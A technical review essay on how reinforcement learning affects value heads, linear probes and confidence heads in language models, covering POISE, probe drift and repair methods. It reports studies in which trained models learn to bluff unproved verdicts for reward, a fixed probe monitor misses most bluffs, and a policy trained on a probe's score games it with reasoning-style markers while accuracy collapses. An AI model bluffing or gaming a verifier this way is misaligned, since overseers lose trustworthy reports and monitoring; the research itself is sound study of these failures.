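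The same reasoning applies to value functions that make a new estimate at every token. The baseline for a token may depend on the text before it, but not on that token or anything after it. PPO can break this rule, depending on a setting called $\lambda$, because it credits a token partly with the change in estimated value that follows it, $V_{t+1} - V_t$, and $V_{t+1}$ depends on the token just chosen. Training then reinforces tokens that raise the estimate, even when the higher estimate is wrong. With $\lambda = 1$ and no discount for delay, the intermediate estimates cancel out and only $R - V_t$ remains.

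These changes in value are hard to predict. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimated the true chance of success at several points in each answer by sampling many continuations. A standard PPO value network predicted the direction of change between neighbouring points correctly 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, which is no better than chance. In one answer, a false claim cut the chance of success by 0.99, while the network's estimate rose by 0.04. The network gave little indication of where an answer went wrong, though a value function can still be useful for telling easy questions from hard ones.

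### A linear value head as the baseline

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, use a linear head on the policy's own activations as the baseline, in a method they call POISE. The usual alternatives are expensive: PPO needs a second full-sized network, and GRPO needs several answers to each question, which leaves room for fewer questions in each batch. If a batch has $B$ answers, with $m$ for each question, the covariance of the gradient estimate is

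$$\frac{1}{B}\Sigma_w + \frac{m}{B}\Sigma_b,$$

where $\Sigma_w$ measures how much gradients vary between answers to the same question and $\Sigma_b$ how much they vary between questions. For the same number of answers and an equally good baseline, more questions with fewer answers each therefore give a less noisy update.

For Qwen3-4B, the head takes 5,123 numbers as input. Of these, 2,560 are the average activations over the last ten tokens of the question, and another 2,560 are the average over the last ten tokens of the model's reasoning. The remaining three measure how uncertain the model was about its next token, with one averaged over the whole output, one over the reasoning, and one over the final answer. The training algorithm already computes everything needed for these inputs.

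The head's inputs include an answer's reasoning, so its prediction can't serve as the baseline for that answer. POISE samples two answers to each question and computes the baseline for each from the activations of the other. It also trains the head to predict from one answer's activations whether the *other* answer was right. The best prediction is the policy's success rate on the question, given what the answer it has read reveals about that rate. This is also the target of a P(IK) head, although POISE's head has read an answer.

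The head is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. At each step, the algorithm first computes the baselines for the new answers and then refits the head on those answers and a store of recent ones. The regression sends no gradient to the trunk, so POISE uses the stop-gradient arrangement with a head that is never more than one step old. (The derivation above isn't quite exact for POISE, because its update also divides by the length of the answer, which depends on the answer. The leftover term can influence how long answers become, but still doesn't reward a higher score.)

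On competition maths, the head's predictions had a correlation of 0.834 with the policy's success rate over eight answers, and an average error of 0.124. Activations from the question alone gave a correlation of 0.569, compared with 0.821 for activations from the reasoning and 0.780 for the uncertainty measures. One attempt therefore predicts a question's difficulty for the policy much better than the question does. The length of the attempt gave only 0.494, so the head doesn't just associate long answers with hard questions. Larger, non-linear heads had lower correlations than the linear one.

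Choi and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B on maths with different baselines. The scores are percentages averaged over seven maths benchmarks, and every method generated the same number of answers per update.

| Baseline | Answers per question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 25.8 |
| Head that reads the same answer | 1 | 40.7 |
| Head that reads only the question | 1 | 47.5 |
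| Separate full-sized value network (PPO) | 1 | 49.3 |
| Head that reads the other answer (POISE) | 2 | 50.1 |

Although the head that read the same answer had more information, it did far worse than the one that read only the question. The policy still improved, as the derivation predicts for a head that distinguishes right from wrong answers imperfectly.

### Comparison with a full-sized value network

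Choi and colleagues also compared how well the linear head and a separate network as large as the policy predict success rates on new questions, using four policies and five datasets. The linear head had the higher correlation in 18 of the 20 cases and the lower average error in 16. The table gives the correlations for two of the policies.

| Task | Qwen3-4B, separate network | Qwen3-4B, linear head | GPT-OSS-120B, separate network | GPT-OSS-120B, linear head |
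|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (DAPO-Math) | 0.676 | 0.870 | 0.495 | 0.661 |
| Maths (DeepScaleR) | 0.384 | 0.609 | 0.531 | 0.806 |
| Coding | 0.056 | 0.612 | 0.602 | 0.623 |
| Tool use | 0.440 | 0.840 | 0.752 | 0.836 |
| Following instructions | 0.150 | 0.642 | 0.341 | 0.671 |

These results favor the linear head, because the separate network saw only the question. When the linear head also used only the question's activations, its correlation on DAPO-Math was 0.569, lower than the separate network's 0.676, although the two figures come from different experiments. With equal inputs, the separate network might well do better, since it is larger. It was also trained on only 4,096 examples, which is very few for fine-tuning a whole language model, and its correlation of 0.056 on coding suggests that it had barely learned the task.

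Full training runs are a fairer test, since PPO's value network reads the answer as the policy generates it and trains for as long as the policy does. Across 17 benchmarks in maths, code, science and other areas, Qwen3-4B averaged 58.1 with POISE and 57.2 with PPO, while OLMo-3-7B averaged 49.9 and 49.3. POISE's lead on Qwen3-4B came from two logic benchmarks, where it averaged 22.3 and PPO 13.5. Without them, PPO would be slightly ahead. On OLMo-3-7B, PPO was ahead in logic, and POISE's lead came from science. These results suggest that the two methods are about equally good, which is a strong result for a head with about 5,000 weights that replaces a network with billions.

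The head's predictions also stayed about equally reliable as the policy improved. During the first 100 steps of the main Qwen3-4B run, the average reward rose from about 0.45 to 0.65, so many of the success rates the head had learned were soon out of date. Every 40 steps, Choi and colleagues sampled eight new answers to each validation question and compared the resulting success rates with the head's predictions. The average error and the correlation stayed stable throughout training. They credit the constant refitting, but they didn't run a fixed head for comparison. The runs were also fairly short, at two days on four GPUs for Qwen3-4B and six days for OLMo-3-7B.

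## What reinforcement learning does to a head that is left alone

Choi and colleagues refit their head at every step, so their results don't show how a fixed head would have performed. A fixed head can fail even if its score isn't used in the reward, because the policy's success rate or the activations can change.

### Rising accuracy and moving activations

Suppose the policy answers 30% of questions correctly and a calibrated head gives the questions an average score of 0.30. Reinforcement learning then raises accuracy to 55%, but every score stays the same. This can happen when the head reads the end of the question, because training can improve later layers and tokens without changing the head's input. The head is now underconfident by 0.25 on average, and its expected calibration error is at least 0.25 for any choice of bins.

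The head is easy to recalibrate if training improves the policy equally on all questions. The input to the sigmoid is the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is −0.85 for a probability of 0.30 and 0.20 for 0.55. If training raised the log-odds of success by 1.05 on every question, adding 1.05 to $b$ would restore the head's calibration.

But policies often improve more on some questions than on others. Say half the questions are algebra, with a success rate of 20%, and half are geometry, with 40%. Training raises algebra to 70% and leaves geometry at 40%, so overall accuracy again goes from 30% to 55%. The head still gives 0.2 to algebra and 0.4 to geometry. Its AUROC falls from 0.62 to 0.35, which is worse than chance, even though the activations it reads have not changed.

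If training changes the activations $h$ by $\Delta h$, the log-odds change by $w \cdot \Delta h$. If every answer's log-odds rise by 2, a score of 0.10 becomes 0.45, 0.50 becomes 0.88, and 0.90 becomes 0.99. AUROC stays the same, and subtracting 2 from $b$ restores the original scores. If $w \cdot \Delta h$ differs between answers, the order of the scores can change too, and no choice of $b$ will restore it.

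Only these changes in the scores are drift. Both problems can occur at once and partly cancel. A question whose success rate rose from 0.30 to 0.55 would get a score of 0.76 after a shift of 2, so the head would be overconfident instead of underconfident. After a shift of 1.05, the score would match the new success rate by chance. An average score that matches the policy's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the head still works after training.

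### A reward that pays for unproved verdicts

The most detailed record of a fixed probe under reinforcement learning comes from Bottman and Oblomkov, who trained models on a logic task in which bluffing could earn reward. Each problem lists some facts, some rules and a goal. For example, the facts might be A and B, the rules "A and B give C" and "C gives D", and the goal D. This goal is derivable, but changing "C gives D" to "F gives D" makes it underivable, because nothing gives F. The real problems have 20 symbols, and their proofs are two or three levels deep.

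The model has to answer DERIVABLE with a proof, or UNDERIVABLE with a list of everything that does follow from the facts. A program checks the proof or the list. The reward is

- 1 for DERIVABLE with a valid proof;
- $b$ for DERIVABLE without a valid proof;
- $r$ for UNDERIVABLE with a valid list;
- 0 for UNDERIVABLE with an invalid list.

The reward of $b$ is deliberate. The task stands in for checking code, where a test can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right. If the reward is based on tests, a model receives it for calling a buggy program "correct" whenever the tests miss the bug.

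On an underivable problem, a bluff (answering DERIVABLE) earns $b$ for certain. An honest attempt earns $r$ with probability $p$, the rate at which the model's lists pass the check. If $k$ of the $n$ answers in a GRPO group are bluffs, the expected advantages (reward minus the group's average) are

$$A_{\text{bluff}} = \frac{n-k}{n}(b - pr), \qquad A_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{k}{n}(pr - b).$$

Training on such a group favours bluffs when $pr/b$ is below 1. The 3-billion-parameter model that Bottman and Oblomkov trained on two-level proofs started with $p = 0.77$, so equal rewards for bluffs and valid attempts would have favoured bluffing.

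Two things complicate this threshold. Derivable problems also train the model to answer DERIVABLE, and early in training it starts giving that answer on underivable problems too. Meanwhile, the model gets better at writing valid lists, which raises $p$. Just below the threshold, the outcome depends on whether attempts become successful enough before bluffs replace them. At $pr/b = 0.95$, all four runs fell to between 6% and 48% honest verdicts on underivable problems, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. In four control runs, a lottery rewarded attempts at the starting success rate whether or not they were valid, so writing better lists did not increase the reward. All four ended with at most 1% honest verdicts. At 0.80 and below, every run from this starting model collapsed in the same way, with or without the lottery.

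### The old probe on the collapsed models

Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe to tell derivable problems from underivable ones. The probe reads the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model gives a verdict. They chose layer 27 because the probe was most accurate there on held-out problems, at 99%. They then applied the probe to the trained models with its weights and cutoff unchanged, and also refitted a probe on each model.

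The table shows some of these runs. In lottery runs, payment for attempts was random.

| Proof depth and reward | $pr/b$ | Honest verdicts | Refitted probe, accuracy | Fixed probe, accuracy | Fixed probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels, checked | 0.40 | 0% | 97.5% | 50.8% | 0.916 |
| Two levels, checked | 0.80 | 0% | 97.5% | 54.2% | 0.966 |
| Two levels, lottery | 0.95 | 1% | 97.9% | 72.5% | 0.987 |
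| Two levels, checked | 0.93 | 35% | 98.3% | 87.1% | 0.999 |
| Two levels, checked | 0.95 | 85% | 98.3% | 95.0% | 0.999 |
| Two levels, checked | 3.00 | 100% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 1.000 |
| Three levels, checked | 0.50 | 0% | 89.2% | 50.8% | 0.895 |
| Three levels, checked | 2.00 | 93% | 89.2% | 92.1% | 0.972 |

Ten of the models trained from the two-level starting point collapsed. In these models, the fixed probe still separated derivable from underivable problems with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, but with its original cutoff it classed 55% to 98% of the underivable problems as derivable. In the runs that ended honest, including those that had fallen and recovered, it classed 91% to 99.6% of all problems correctly.

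A positive score means "derivable". In the honest runs, underivable problems had average scores between −9 and −18. In the collapsed runs, their averages were between +2 and +13, while derivable problems stayed at +22 to +27. Training had moved the underivable class towards the derivable one without making them overlap much, whereas the shift in the earlier example was uniform. Any cutoff between +13 and +22 would lie between the two class averages in all ten collapsed models.

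Moving the cutoff wouldn't recover all the lost accuracy. If the scores in each class followed bell curves of equal width, the best cutoff would give about 84% accuracy at an AUROC of 0.916 and about 94% at 0.987. The refitted probes reached 97.5% to 98.8% on the same ten models. So most of the damage was to the cutoff, and the rest was to the direction $w$.

How well a fixed probe lasted also depended on its layer. At layer 25, a fixed probe kept an AUROC of at least 0.99 in all ten collapsed models. The layer 27 probe had been more accurate before training, so accuracy at that stage was a poor guide to which probe would last. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that the largest change in any feature grew from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.060 at layer 27. Heads that read the last layers, as many do, may therefore be more exposed to drift.

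The experiment is limited by its single small model, its artificial task, and a probe that was almost perfect at the start. On the harder three-level problems, where the starting probe was only 90% accurate, the fixed probe's AUROC in collapsed models was between 0.895 and 0.953. Refitting the probe restored its accuracy to 88–90%, about the same as before training.

### The truth of the problem and the correctness of the answer

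Bottman and Oblomkov's probe differs from a confidence head because it predicts whether the goal is derivable, which training can't change. A confidence head predicts whether the policy's answer is correct, and the collapse changed that for almost every underivable problem.

A head fitted to predict whether the verdict is right would have had hardly any errors to learn from, because the starting model gave the right verdict on about 99% of underivable problems and rarely got derivable ones wrong. The head could do well by giving 0.99 to every problem. After the collapse, the policy answers DERIVABLE to every problem, so if half the problems are derivable, half its verdicts are right. If the head's scores stayed at 0.99, its Brier score would be about 0.49, compared with 0.25 for a constant score of 0.5.

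The trunk still contains the information a good confidence head needs. For a policy that always answers DERIVABLE, "the answer is correct" and "the problem is derivable" are equivalent, so a refitted confidence head should do about as well as the refitted truth probe. But the old confidence head's training did not reward separating derivable problems from the rest, because both classes had the same label. The head needs new labels before it can use that distinction.

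Another possible confidence score is the truth probe's probability for whichever verdict the policy gives. This score uses the policy's current answer, so it doesn't depend on how often the policy used to be right. In a fully collapsed model, its AUROC for correct answers equals the probe's AUROC for derivable problems, which was 0.92 to 0.99. The score therefore ranks answers very well, but the old cutoff again causes errors. On 55% to 98% of underivable problems, the fixed probe agrees with the bluffing policy's wrong verdict. A monitor that raised an alarm only when the two disagreed would miss all of these bluffs.

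There may be a reason for this agreement. The starting model mostly answered truthfully, so the probe's direction, which separated true problems from false ones, probably overlapped with the direction that determined the verdict. Training to change the verdict would then also move the activations along the probe's direction.

*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* provides weaker evidence that reinforcement learning can affect information about a problem differently from information about a model's success. Lugoloobi and Russell refitted probes at checkpoints of a 1.5-billion-parameter model during GRPO on maths. Difficulty ratings based on human results became easier to read from the activations, while ratings based on language models' success became harder to read. However, the two kinds of rating came from different sets of problems, and the second described the success of other models,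 so a head that predicts the current policy's own success might behave differently.

### A direction can rotate while the distinction survives

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared a 0.6-billion-parameter model with a public checkpoint trained by GRPO on grade-school maths. A probe fitted on either model separated 200 maths problems from 200 factual questions with an AUROC of 1.00. But the cosine between the two probes' directions averaged 0.445 across the layers, an angle of about 64 degrees, and fell as low as 0.173. At the last layer, the same prompt's activations in the two models had an average cosine of 0.49.

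Nabi never applied the old probe to the new checkpoint, so it is unclear whether the probe still works. When two classes are easy to separate, many different directions can separate them. Within the starting model, Nabi also computed a direction from the difference between the class averages. This direction and the probe's both separated the classes almost perfectly, but their cosine similarity was about 0.85 on average and as low as 0.73 near layer 15. Some of the difference in direction between the old and new probes may therefore exist because many directions work, but probably not all of it, since the activations themselves moved so much.

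The survival of the distinction is less impressive than an AUROC of 1.00 suggests, because a classifier that only counted words reached 0.991. The two groups come from different datasets with different vocabularies, and a language model can hardly stop representing which words are in its prompt. It is usually much harder to detect whether an answer is correct.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted probes on four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters to detect harmful requests, then applied the same probes to two successors of each model. One successor was fine-tuned on the reasoning of a stronger model, and the other was tuned to follow instructions. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC on the main test set changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

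Such angles can be harmless. If the two classes form round clouds of equal width, a probe at an angle $\theta$ to the best direction keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the distance between their centres. A rotation of 30 degrees therefore lowers an AUROC of 0.90 only to about 0.87, while 64 degrees lowers it to about 0.71. The probes that Tsatsos transferred to the fine-tuned reasoning models kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% that this formula predicts from their angles. Some of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect the probe's output.

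As in the logic task, the cutoffs were less stable than the ranking. At a fixed cutoff, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming requests on the base models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. Most of this change does not show up in AUROC.

### Checkpoints that barely moved

Tsatsos had also planned to test models trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone. In a preliminary run, the old probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.002 on these checkpoints. This is weak evidence that probes survive reinforcement learning, because the activations had hardly changed. For the same prompt, the cosine between a checkpoint's activations and the base model's was at least 0.9998, an angle of at most about one degree, and the cosine between their harmfulness directions was at least 0.999. By the formula above, a rotation that small would lower an AUROC of 0.90 by about 0.0002.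 Even a very fragile probe would have passed, so Tsatsos left the checkpoints out of the main study.

A reassuring result is informative only if a bad head could have failed the test. The activations changed too little for that, at least on these prompts. The training rewarded success at maths, while the probes were applied to requests for things like dangerous advice. Training might have changed the activations much more on maths problems, where one would use a head that predicts correct maths answers. A nearly unchanged AUROC also can't rule out a uniform shift in the scores.

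Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning makes only small changes to a network's representations. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared models that had learned a new task equally well by reinforcement learning and by supervised fine-tuning. Similarity to the starting model's representations was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, on a scale where 1 means no measured difference. But the comparison used random Wikipedia paragraphs, which have little to do with the new task. The measure also depends on which texts have similar activations to each other, so rotating all the activations together wouldn't lower the score but could ruin a fixed head.

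The changes can be large, as in the checkpoint where Nabi found a last-layer cosine of 0.49. Nabi didn't train that checkpoint, so it is hard to say which part of its training was responsible. Longer training can also do more damage. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found that the set of active features changed gradually, and that its overlap with the starting set had fallen to 0.716 by the end. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, the accuracy of a fixed probe fell steadily over the sampled checkpoints of a 2,400-step coding run. A test after the first few steps could have missed most of that loss. Anyone who reports that a head still works after training should therefore also report how far the activations moved on the questions the head is meant to score.

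### Does a changed trunk make a head dishonest?

People often argue that reinforcement learning makes a fixed head dishonest, but this argument depends on several unstated premises, some of which hold up better than others. The argument is that reinforcement learning changes the trunk, which the head reads, so the head's score is no longer the best estimate that $h$ allows.

It requires the trunk to change on the questions that the head scores. The trunk often does change on them, by amounts ranging from the one-degree rotation in Tsatsos's checkpoints to the large changes that Nabi measured.

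The change in activations, $\Delta h$, affects the score only through its component along $w$. With 2,560 activations, a change in a random direction typically has only about 2% of its length along $w$. But training doesn't move activations at random. In the collapsed logic models, it moved the activations for underivable problems a long way along the probe's direction. A head is probably more exposed to this kind of change when the property it measures is closely tied to the rewarded behaviour, and for a correctness head under a correctness reward, that tie is about as close as it can be.

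The weakest premise is that any change in the score makes it wrong. The policy's chance of success also changes, and the score might change with it. Suppose that when the policy learns to answer new questions, the trunk starts to represent them like questions the policy could always answer. Their scores would then rise as they should, and a fixed head could stay calibrated throughout training. The truth-probe results don't rule this out, because truth doesn't change with the policy. Testing this possibility requires a fixed head that predicts correctness while the policy improves, as in the Countdown experiment.

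A head can also become unreliable when the trunk stays the same, contrary to what the argument suggests. In the algebra example, the head's input activations never changed, but its ranking became worse than chance. A changed trunk is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for an unreliable head. It is a good reason to test the head again on fresh answers, and the decision to keep using the head should depend on the result.

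### Recalibrating, realigning and refitting

If the test shows a problem, there are several repairs, which differ in what they change and in the labels they need.

| Repair | What it changes | Fresh correctness labels | What it can fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-centring | Subtracts the average change in the activations | none | a uniform shift |
| Realignment | Maps new activations back to old ones | none | rotation and other linear changes |
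| Recalibration | Adjusts the score, keeping its order | some | a uniform shift, or an even rise in accuracy |
| Refitting | Fits $w$ and $b$ again | usually more | any failure, if a linear head can still read the information |

Recalibration usually means replacing the log-odds $z$ with $az + c$, where $a$ is positive, and fitting $a$ and $c$ on fresh labelled answers. In the uniform shift example, $a = 1$ and $c = -2$. Recalibration can't help in the algebra example, because the scores are in the wrong order and a positive $a$ keeps them in that order.

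*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studied probes that serve as safety filters and found, as in the logic task, that they still separate the classes after model updates but the fixed cutoff fails. It also cites work on compressed models in which re-centring reversed most of the drop in detections at a fixed cutoff. Re-centring is less suitable when only one class moves. If the two classes are equally common, it removes half of the moving class's shift and pushes the other class the same distance in the wrong direction.

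Realignment is more flexible. It fits a linear map from the new trunk's activations to the old trunk's on the same prompts, then applies the old head to the mapped activations. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this on small models during continued training without reinforcement learning. The fixed probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps, but realignment restored their performance in all nine cases. Rotation alone accounted for about half of the drift.

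For a confidence head, though, realignment only recovers the scores that the old trunk would have given, and those estimated the old policy's chance of success. If accuracy has risen from 30% to 55%, a perfectly realigned head is still underconfident by 25 percentage points. Realignment and re-centring can't correct for a change in the policy's success rate because they don't use information about which answers the new policy gets right. Truth probes don't have this problem, which is one reason their results make label-free repairs look better than they would be for confidence heads.

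Refitting the head can deal with both problems if the network still contains the information. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* cites a study by Duan in which retraining a probe recovered a median of 98% of the AUROC that a fixed one had lost, across 42 combinations. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, the recovery was only partial. If a refitted linear head also does worse than before, the next thing to try is a larger head or a different layer.

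During training, labels for refitting are often already available, because a program marks every answer. Refitting to these marks works only if the reward is a reliable label. In Bottman and Oblomkov's task, an unproved DERIVABLE receives a reward of $b$ whether or not the goal is derivable. A head refitted to predict that reward would therefore give a bluff the same score as an honest but unproved answer. Bottman and Oblomkov could refit their probes to the truth because they had generated the problems and knew which goals were derivable.

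## The Countdown experiment: one correctness head used for selection and as reward

Bottman and Oblomkov's probe predicted a fact about each problem that training could not change. Yeung and Ramaswamy's Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (2026), studied a head that predicts whether the policy's own answer is correct. The head, a linear probe, first helped choose among finished answers and then replaced the reward, on a task where a program can check every answer exactly.

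In a Countdown puzzle, the policy has to combine three or four small whole numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. For 97, 11 and 46 with a target of 62, a correct answer is 97 − 46 + 11. The checker gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a readable but wrong one, and 0 if it finds no answer.

The policy is Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters that had already learned the task from worked examples. Yeung and Ramaswamy trained it on the checker's reward for 100 steps of RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same problem. The policy's accuracy on held-out problems rose from 29% to 55%.

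The probe reads layer 16 at the token that ends the reasoning, just before the answer. By then the reasoning will often contain the equation, so the probe is closer to a head that scores finished answers than to a P(IK) head.

### What task reward did to the probe

A probe fitted before reinforcement learning had an AUROC of 0.904 on 406 held-out problems, and one fitted afterwards had 0.980. (The project's summary gives 0.912 and 0.982.) The average AUROC within single problems also rose, from 0.882 to 0.927, so the probe was not just recognising hard problems.

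The policy often gave several answers in one output, so Yeung and Ramaswamy could also compare scores within a single output. They fitted another probe at the start of each answer. In the 490 outputs where the first answer was right and the last was wrong, the probe's average score fell from 0.856 to 0.154. In the 150 outputs that went from wrong to right, it rose from 0.156 to 0.580.

They conclude that task reward strengthened the trunk's representation of correctness. But training also changed the texts the policy writes, and the later policy's mistakes may be easier to detect. Running the earlier and later trunks on the same texts would separate the two explanations.

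The project also tested a fixed correctness head, a probe fitted before reinforcement learning, on the improved policy. It reached an AUROC of 0.953, which is 0.029 below the refitted probe and higher than its own AUROC on the original policy. The change in the policy therefore did little damage to the probe's ranking, even though the policy's accuracy had nearly doubled.

Calibration seems to have transferred less well. At the start of the reward runs described below, the probe fitted on the later policy scored answers from both policies. Its average score was 0.45 for the later policy, whose accuracy was 0.57, and 0.47 for the earlier one, whose accuracy was 0.30. Choosing between the policies by average score would therefore have favored the less accurate one. However, Yeung and Ramaswamy report that the average score matched accuracy to within 0.4 percentage points on the held-out problems,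 and they don't explain the discrepancy.

### Selecting answers with the score

The probe was very useful for choosing among answers from the policy it was fitted on.

| Use of the score | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (one sample per problem) | 54.9% |
| Pick the highest-scoring of 16 samples | 67.0% |
| Sample until a score reaches 0.95, up to 16 times | 67.5% |
| Answer only about half of the problems | 98.0% |
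| Answer only about a third of the problems | 99.2% |

Stopping sampling once an answer scored 0.95 took 6.3 samples on average, about 60% fewer than always drawing 16. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, picking the best of 16 raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points instead of 12.1. That model was about 93% accurate on the half of the problems it answered.

The gain of 12.1 points is relative to a single sample, but someone who draws 16 samples could also take a majority vote. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) made that comparison with 32 answers per question from a 14-billion-parameter model. On TriviaQA, the answer with the highest probe score was right 77.8% of the time and the majority answer 77.1%. On another set of factual questions, the highest-scoring answer was right 45.8% of the time and the majority answer 49.2%.

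Simple features of the text can work about as well as a probe for choosing among answers. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a probe chose among four answers to each of 39 logic questions and picked a correct one 34 times. A selector that used only text features, such as length and whether the answer was complete, picked a correct one 35 times. The probe was more useful for deciding when to abstain. When the model answered 70% of the questions, accuracy was 92.6% with the probe and 88.4% with text features alone.

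Countdown's abstention result is therefore probably the more important of the two in practice, although it too lacks a comparison with signals that take less compute. At 98%, it is close to the best possible result.

### The score as the only reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy then replaced the checker's reward with the probe's score and trained for another 100 steps with the same settings. The checker still recorded accuracy but did not affect training. One run started from the policy already trained on task reward (the late start), and the other from the policy before any reinforcement learning (the early start). Both used the probe fitted on the task-trained policy.

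| Step | Late start: score | Late start: accuracy | Early start: score | Early start: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.452 | 0.572 | 0.471 | 0.298 |
| 20 | 0.561 | 0.582 | 0.863 | 0.190 |
| 40 | 0.687 | 0.528 | 0.957 | 0.215 |
| 60 | 0.947 | 0.385 | 0.990 | 0.203 |
| 99 | 0.991 | 0.321 | 0.990 | 0.166 |

Both runs ended with an average score of 0.99 and much lower accuracy than they started with. By then the expected calibration error was at least 0.67 for the late start and at least 0.82 for the early start, however the scores are binned.

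In the late-start run, accuracy was still at its starting level after 20 steps, so an early check would have found nothing wrong. The early-start run failed almost at once. Its policy differed from the one the probe was fitted on, which may be why the score was easier to raise without solving the puzzles.

On held-out problems, accuracy fell from 55% to 24% in the late-start run, below the 29% the model had before any reinforcement learning. The early-start run ended at 7%. The training figures may look milder because they include the 0.1 the checker gives for readable wrong answers. If every answer at the last step was readable, the recorded values of 0.321 and 0.166 correspond to accuracies of 25% and 7%, which nearly match the held-out results.

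These runs used one task, one training algorithm and the 0.5-billion-parameter model. At 1.5 billion parameters, Yeung and Ramaswamy tested only the probe's accuracy and its use for selection, so the collapse might look different in a larger model.

### How a wrong answer can score 0.99

The probe learned from answers in which correctness tended to go with a certain style of reasoning. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven markers of this style, such as "let me", "step by step", numbered steps and claims to have verified the result. Under task reward, outputs averaged 2.0 markers, and the count correlated with correctness at 0.32. After the early-start run with the probe's score as reward, the average was 4.3 and the correlation had fallen to 0.03. Every output had at least three markers, compared with 15% before.

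The arithmetic in responses written in this style had become much worse. For the puzzle with 97, 11 and 46, the policy's response now began by introducing a step-by-step analysis and gave the answer (97 − 11) − (46 − 97), which uses 97 twice and equals 137 instead of the target, 62.

An invented example shows how a head can rank answers well and still be vulnerable to this. Let its log-odds be

$$4c + 1.5s - 5,$$

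where $c$ is 1 if the equation works and 0 if it doesn't, and $s$ is the number of style markers. Among answers with two markers, the right ones score 0.88 and the wrong ones 0.12. But a wrong answer with five markers scores 0.92. As long as few wrong answers have that many markers, the head's AUROC stays high.

Choosing among 16 samples rarely yields such an answer. If 0.5% of the policy's outputs are wrong answers in this style, about 8% of sets of 16 contain at least one. Training on the score makes these answers more common at every step, so the next step has more of them to reinforce. If each step multiplied their odds by 1.1, they would make up almost 99% of outputs after 100 steps. The AlphaFold searches found sequences with misleading scores through the same kind of repetition.

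Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, found a similar link between form and reward in another model's training data. They trained a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features that are mostly zero, on high-reward and low-reward answers. Some features separated the two groups, but much of the difference was whether the answer was complete. A boxed final result appeared in 99% of the high-reward answers and 69% of the low-reward ones. A classifier given only the length, whether the reasoning had ended and whether there was a boxed result reached an AUROC of 0.70. A head fitted to such data could learn a good deal about form as well as correctness.

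The evidence for style in Countdown is incomplete, though. The markers became more common as the score rose, but Yeung and Ramaswamy don't show that adding them to a text raises its score. A correlation of 0.32 is also far too weak to explain an AUROC of 0.98. The probe must therefore have detected much more than these markers.

The marker counts come only from the early-start run. In the late-start run, the policy developed a habit of giving many answers, which the project presents as another way of exploiting the probe. But in other runs, the training program cut off each output after its first answer. If it did so here too, extra answers could not have earned any reward, and the habit was a side effect.

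Yeung and Ramaswamy suggest fitting the probe on right and wrong solutions rewritten in the same neutral prose. They haven't tested whether such a probe would still be accurate, or whether it would stay accurate when used as a reward.

### What "gradient access" means here

The project attributes its results to how much "gradient access" the policy had to the probe. The term is misleading because no gradient passed from the score into the policy. A frozen copy of the model processed each text, the probe turned the copy's activations into a number, and RLOO used that number as the reward, just as it would use the checker's verdict. The score affected the policy only by determining which answers training reinforced, so a stop-gradient on the head would not have prevented the collapse.

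But the frozen copy changed between rounds, because the program reloaded it from the latest checkpoint. The policy could raise its score by writing different texts or, from the next round on, by representing the same texts differently. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which uses a probe to reward a model for generating useful training tasks, rules out the second possibility by using a reference model that never changes. Scoring the final Countdown texts with the original trunk would show how much each of these changes contributed to the score.

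Yeung and Ramaswamy tested *steering*, which adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes. Before training on the score, steering along the probe's direction changed accuracy by −7 to +2 percentage points relative to a random direction, depending on the strength. After the late-start run, the differences were +4, +8 and −5. They take the 8-point difference as evidence that the direction had begun to control the model's answers. But each test used about 97 outputs, so a difference between two accuracies has a standard error of roughly 6 points, and chance could easily produce these results.

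*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tried seven ways of choosing a direction to steer a model towards correct answers, and none consistently raised success either. One method trained a small adapter by reinforcement learning. Its reward rose during training, but on 12 held-out tasks it did no better than a random direction of the same size.

### Keeping the checker in the reward

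Yeung and Ramaswamy also tried two designs that use both the checker and the probe. One multiplies the checker's reward by the probe's score. A wrong answer can then receive at most 0.1, whatever its score, but the reward still favors right answers written in a style that the probe scores highly. The other uses the probe to select answers. The policy writes eight answers to each problem, training ignores the four with the lowest scores, and the checker alone rewards the rest.

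| Training design | First answer correct | Answers per output |
|---|---|---|
| Checker alone | 58.3% | 1.83 |
| Checker multiplied by score | 61.1% | 2.32 |
| Checker, with the score selecting four of eight | 59.8% | 0.91 |

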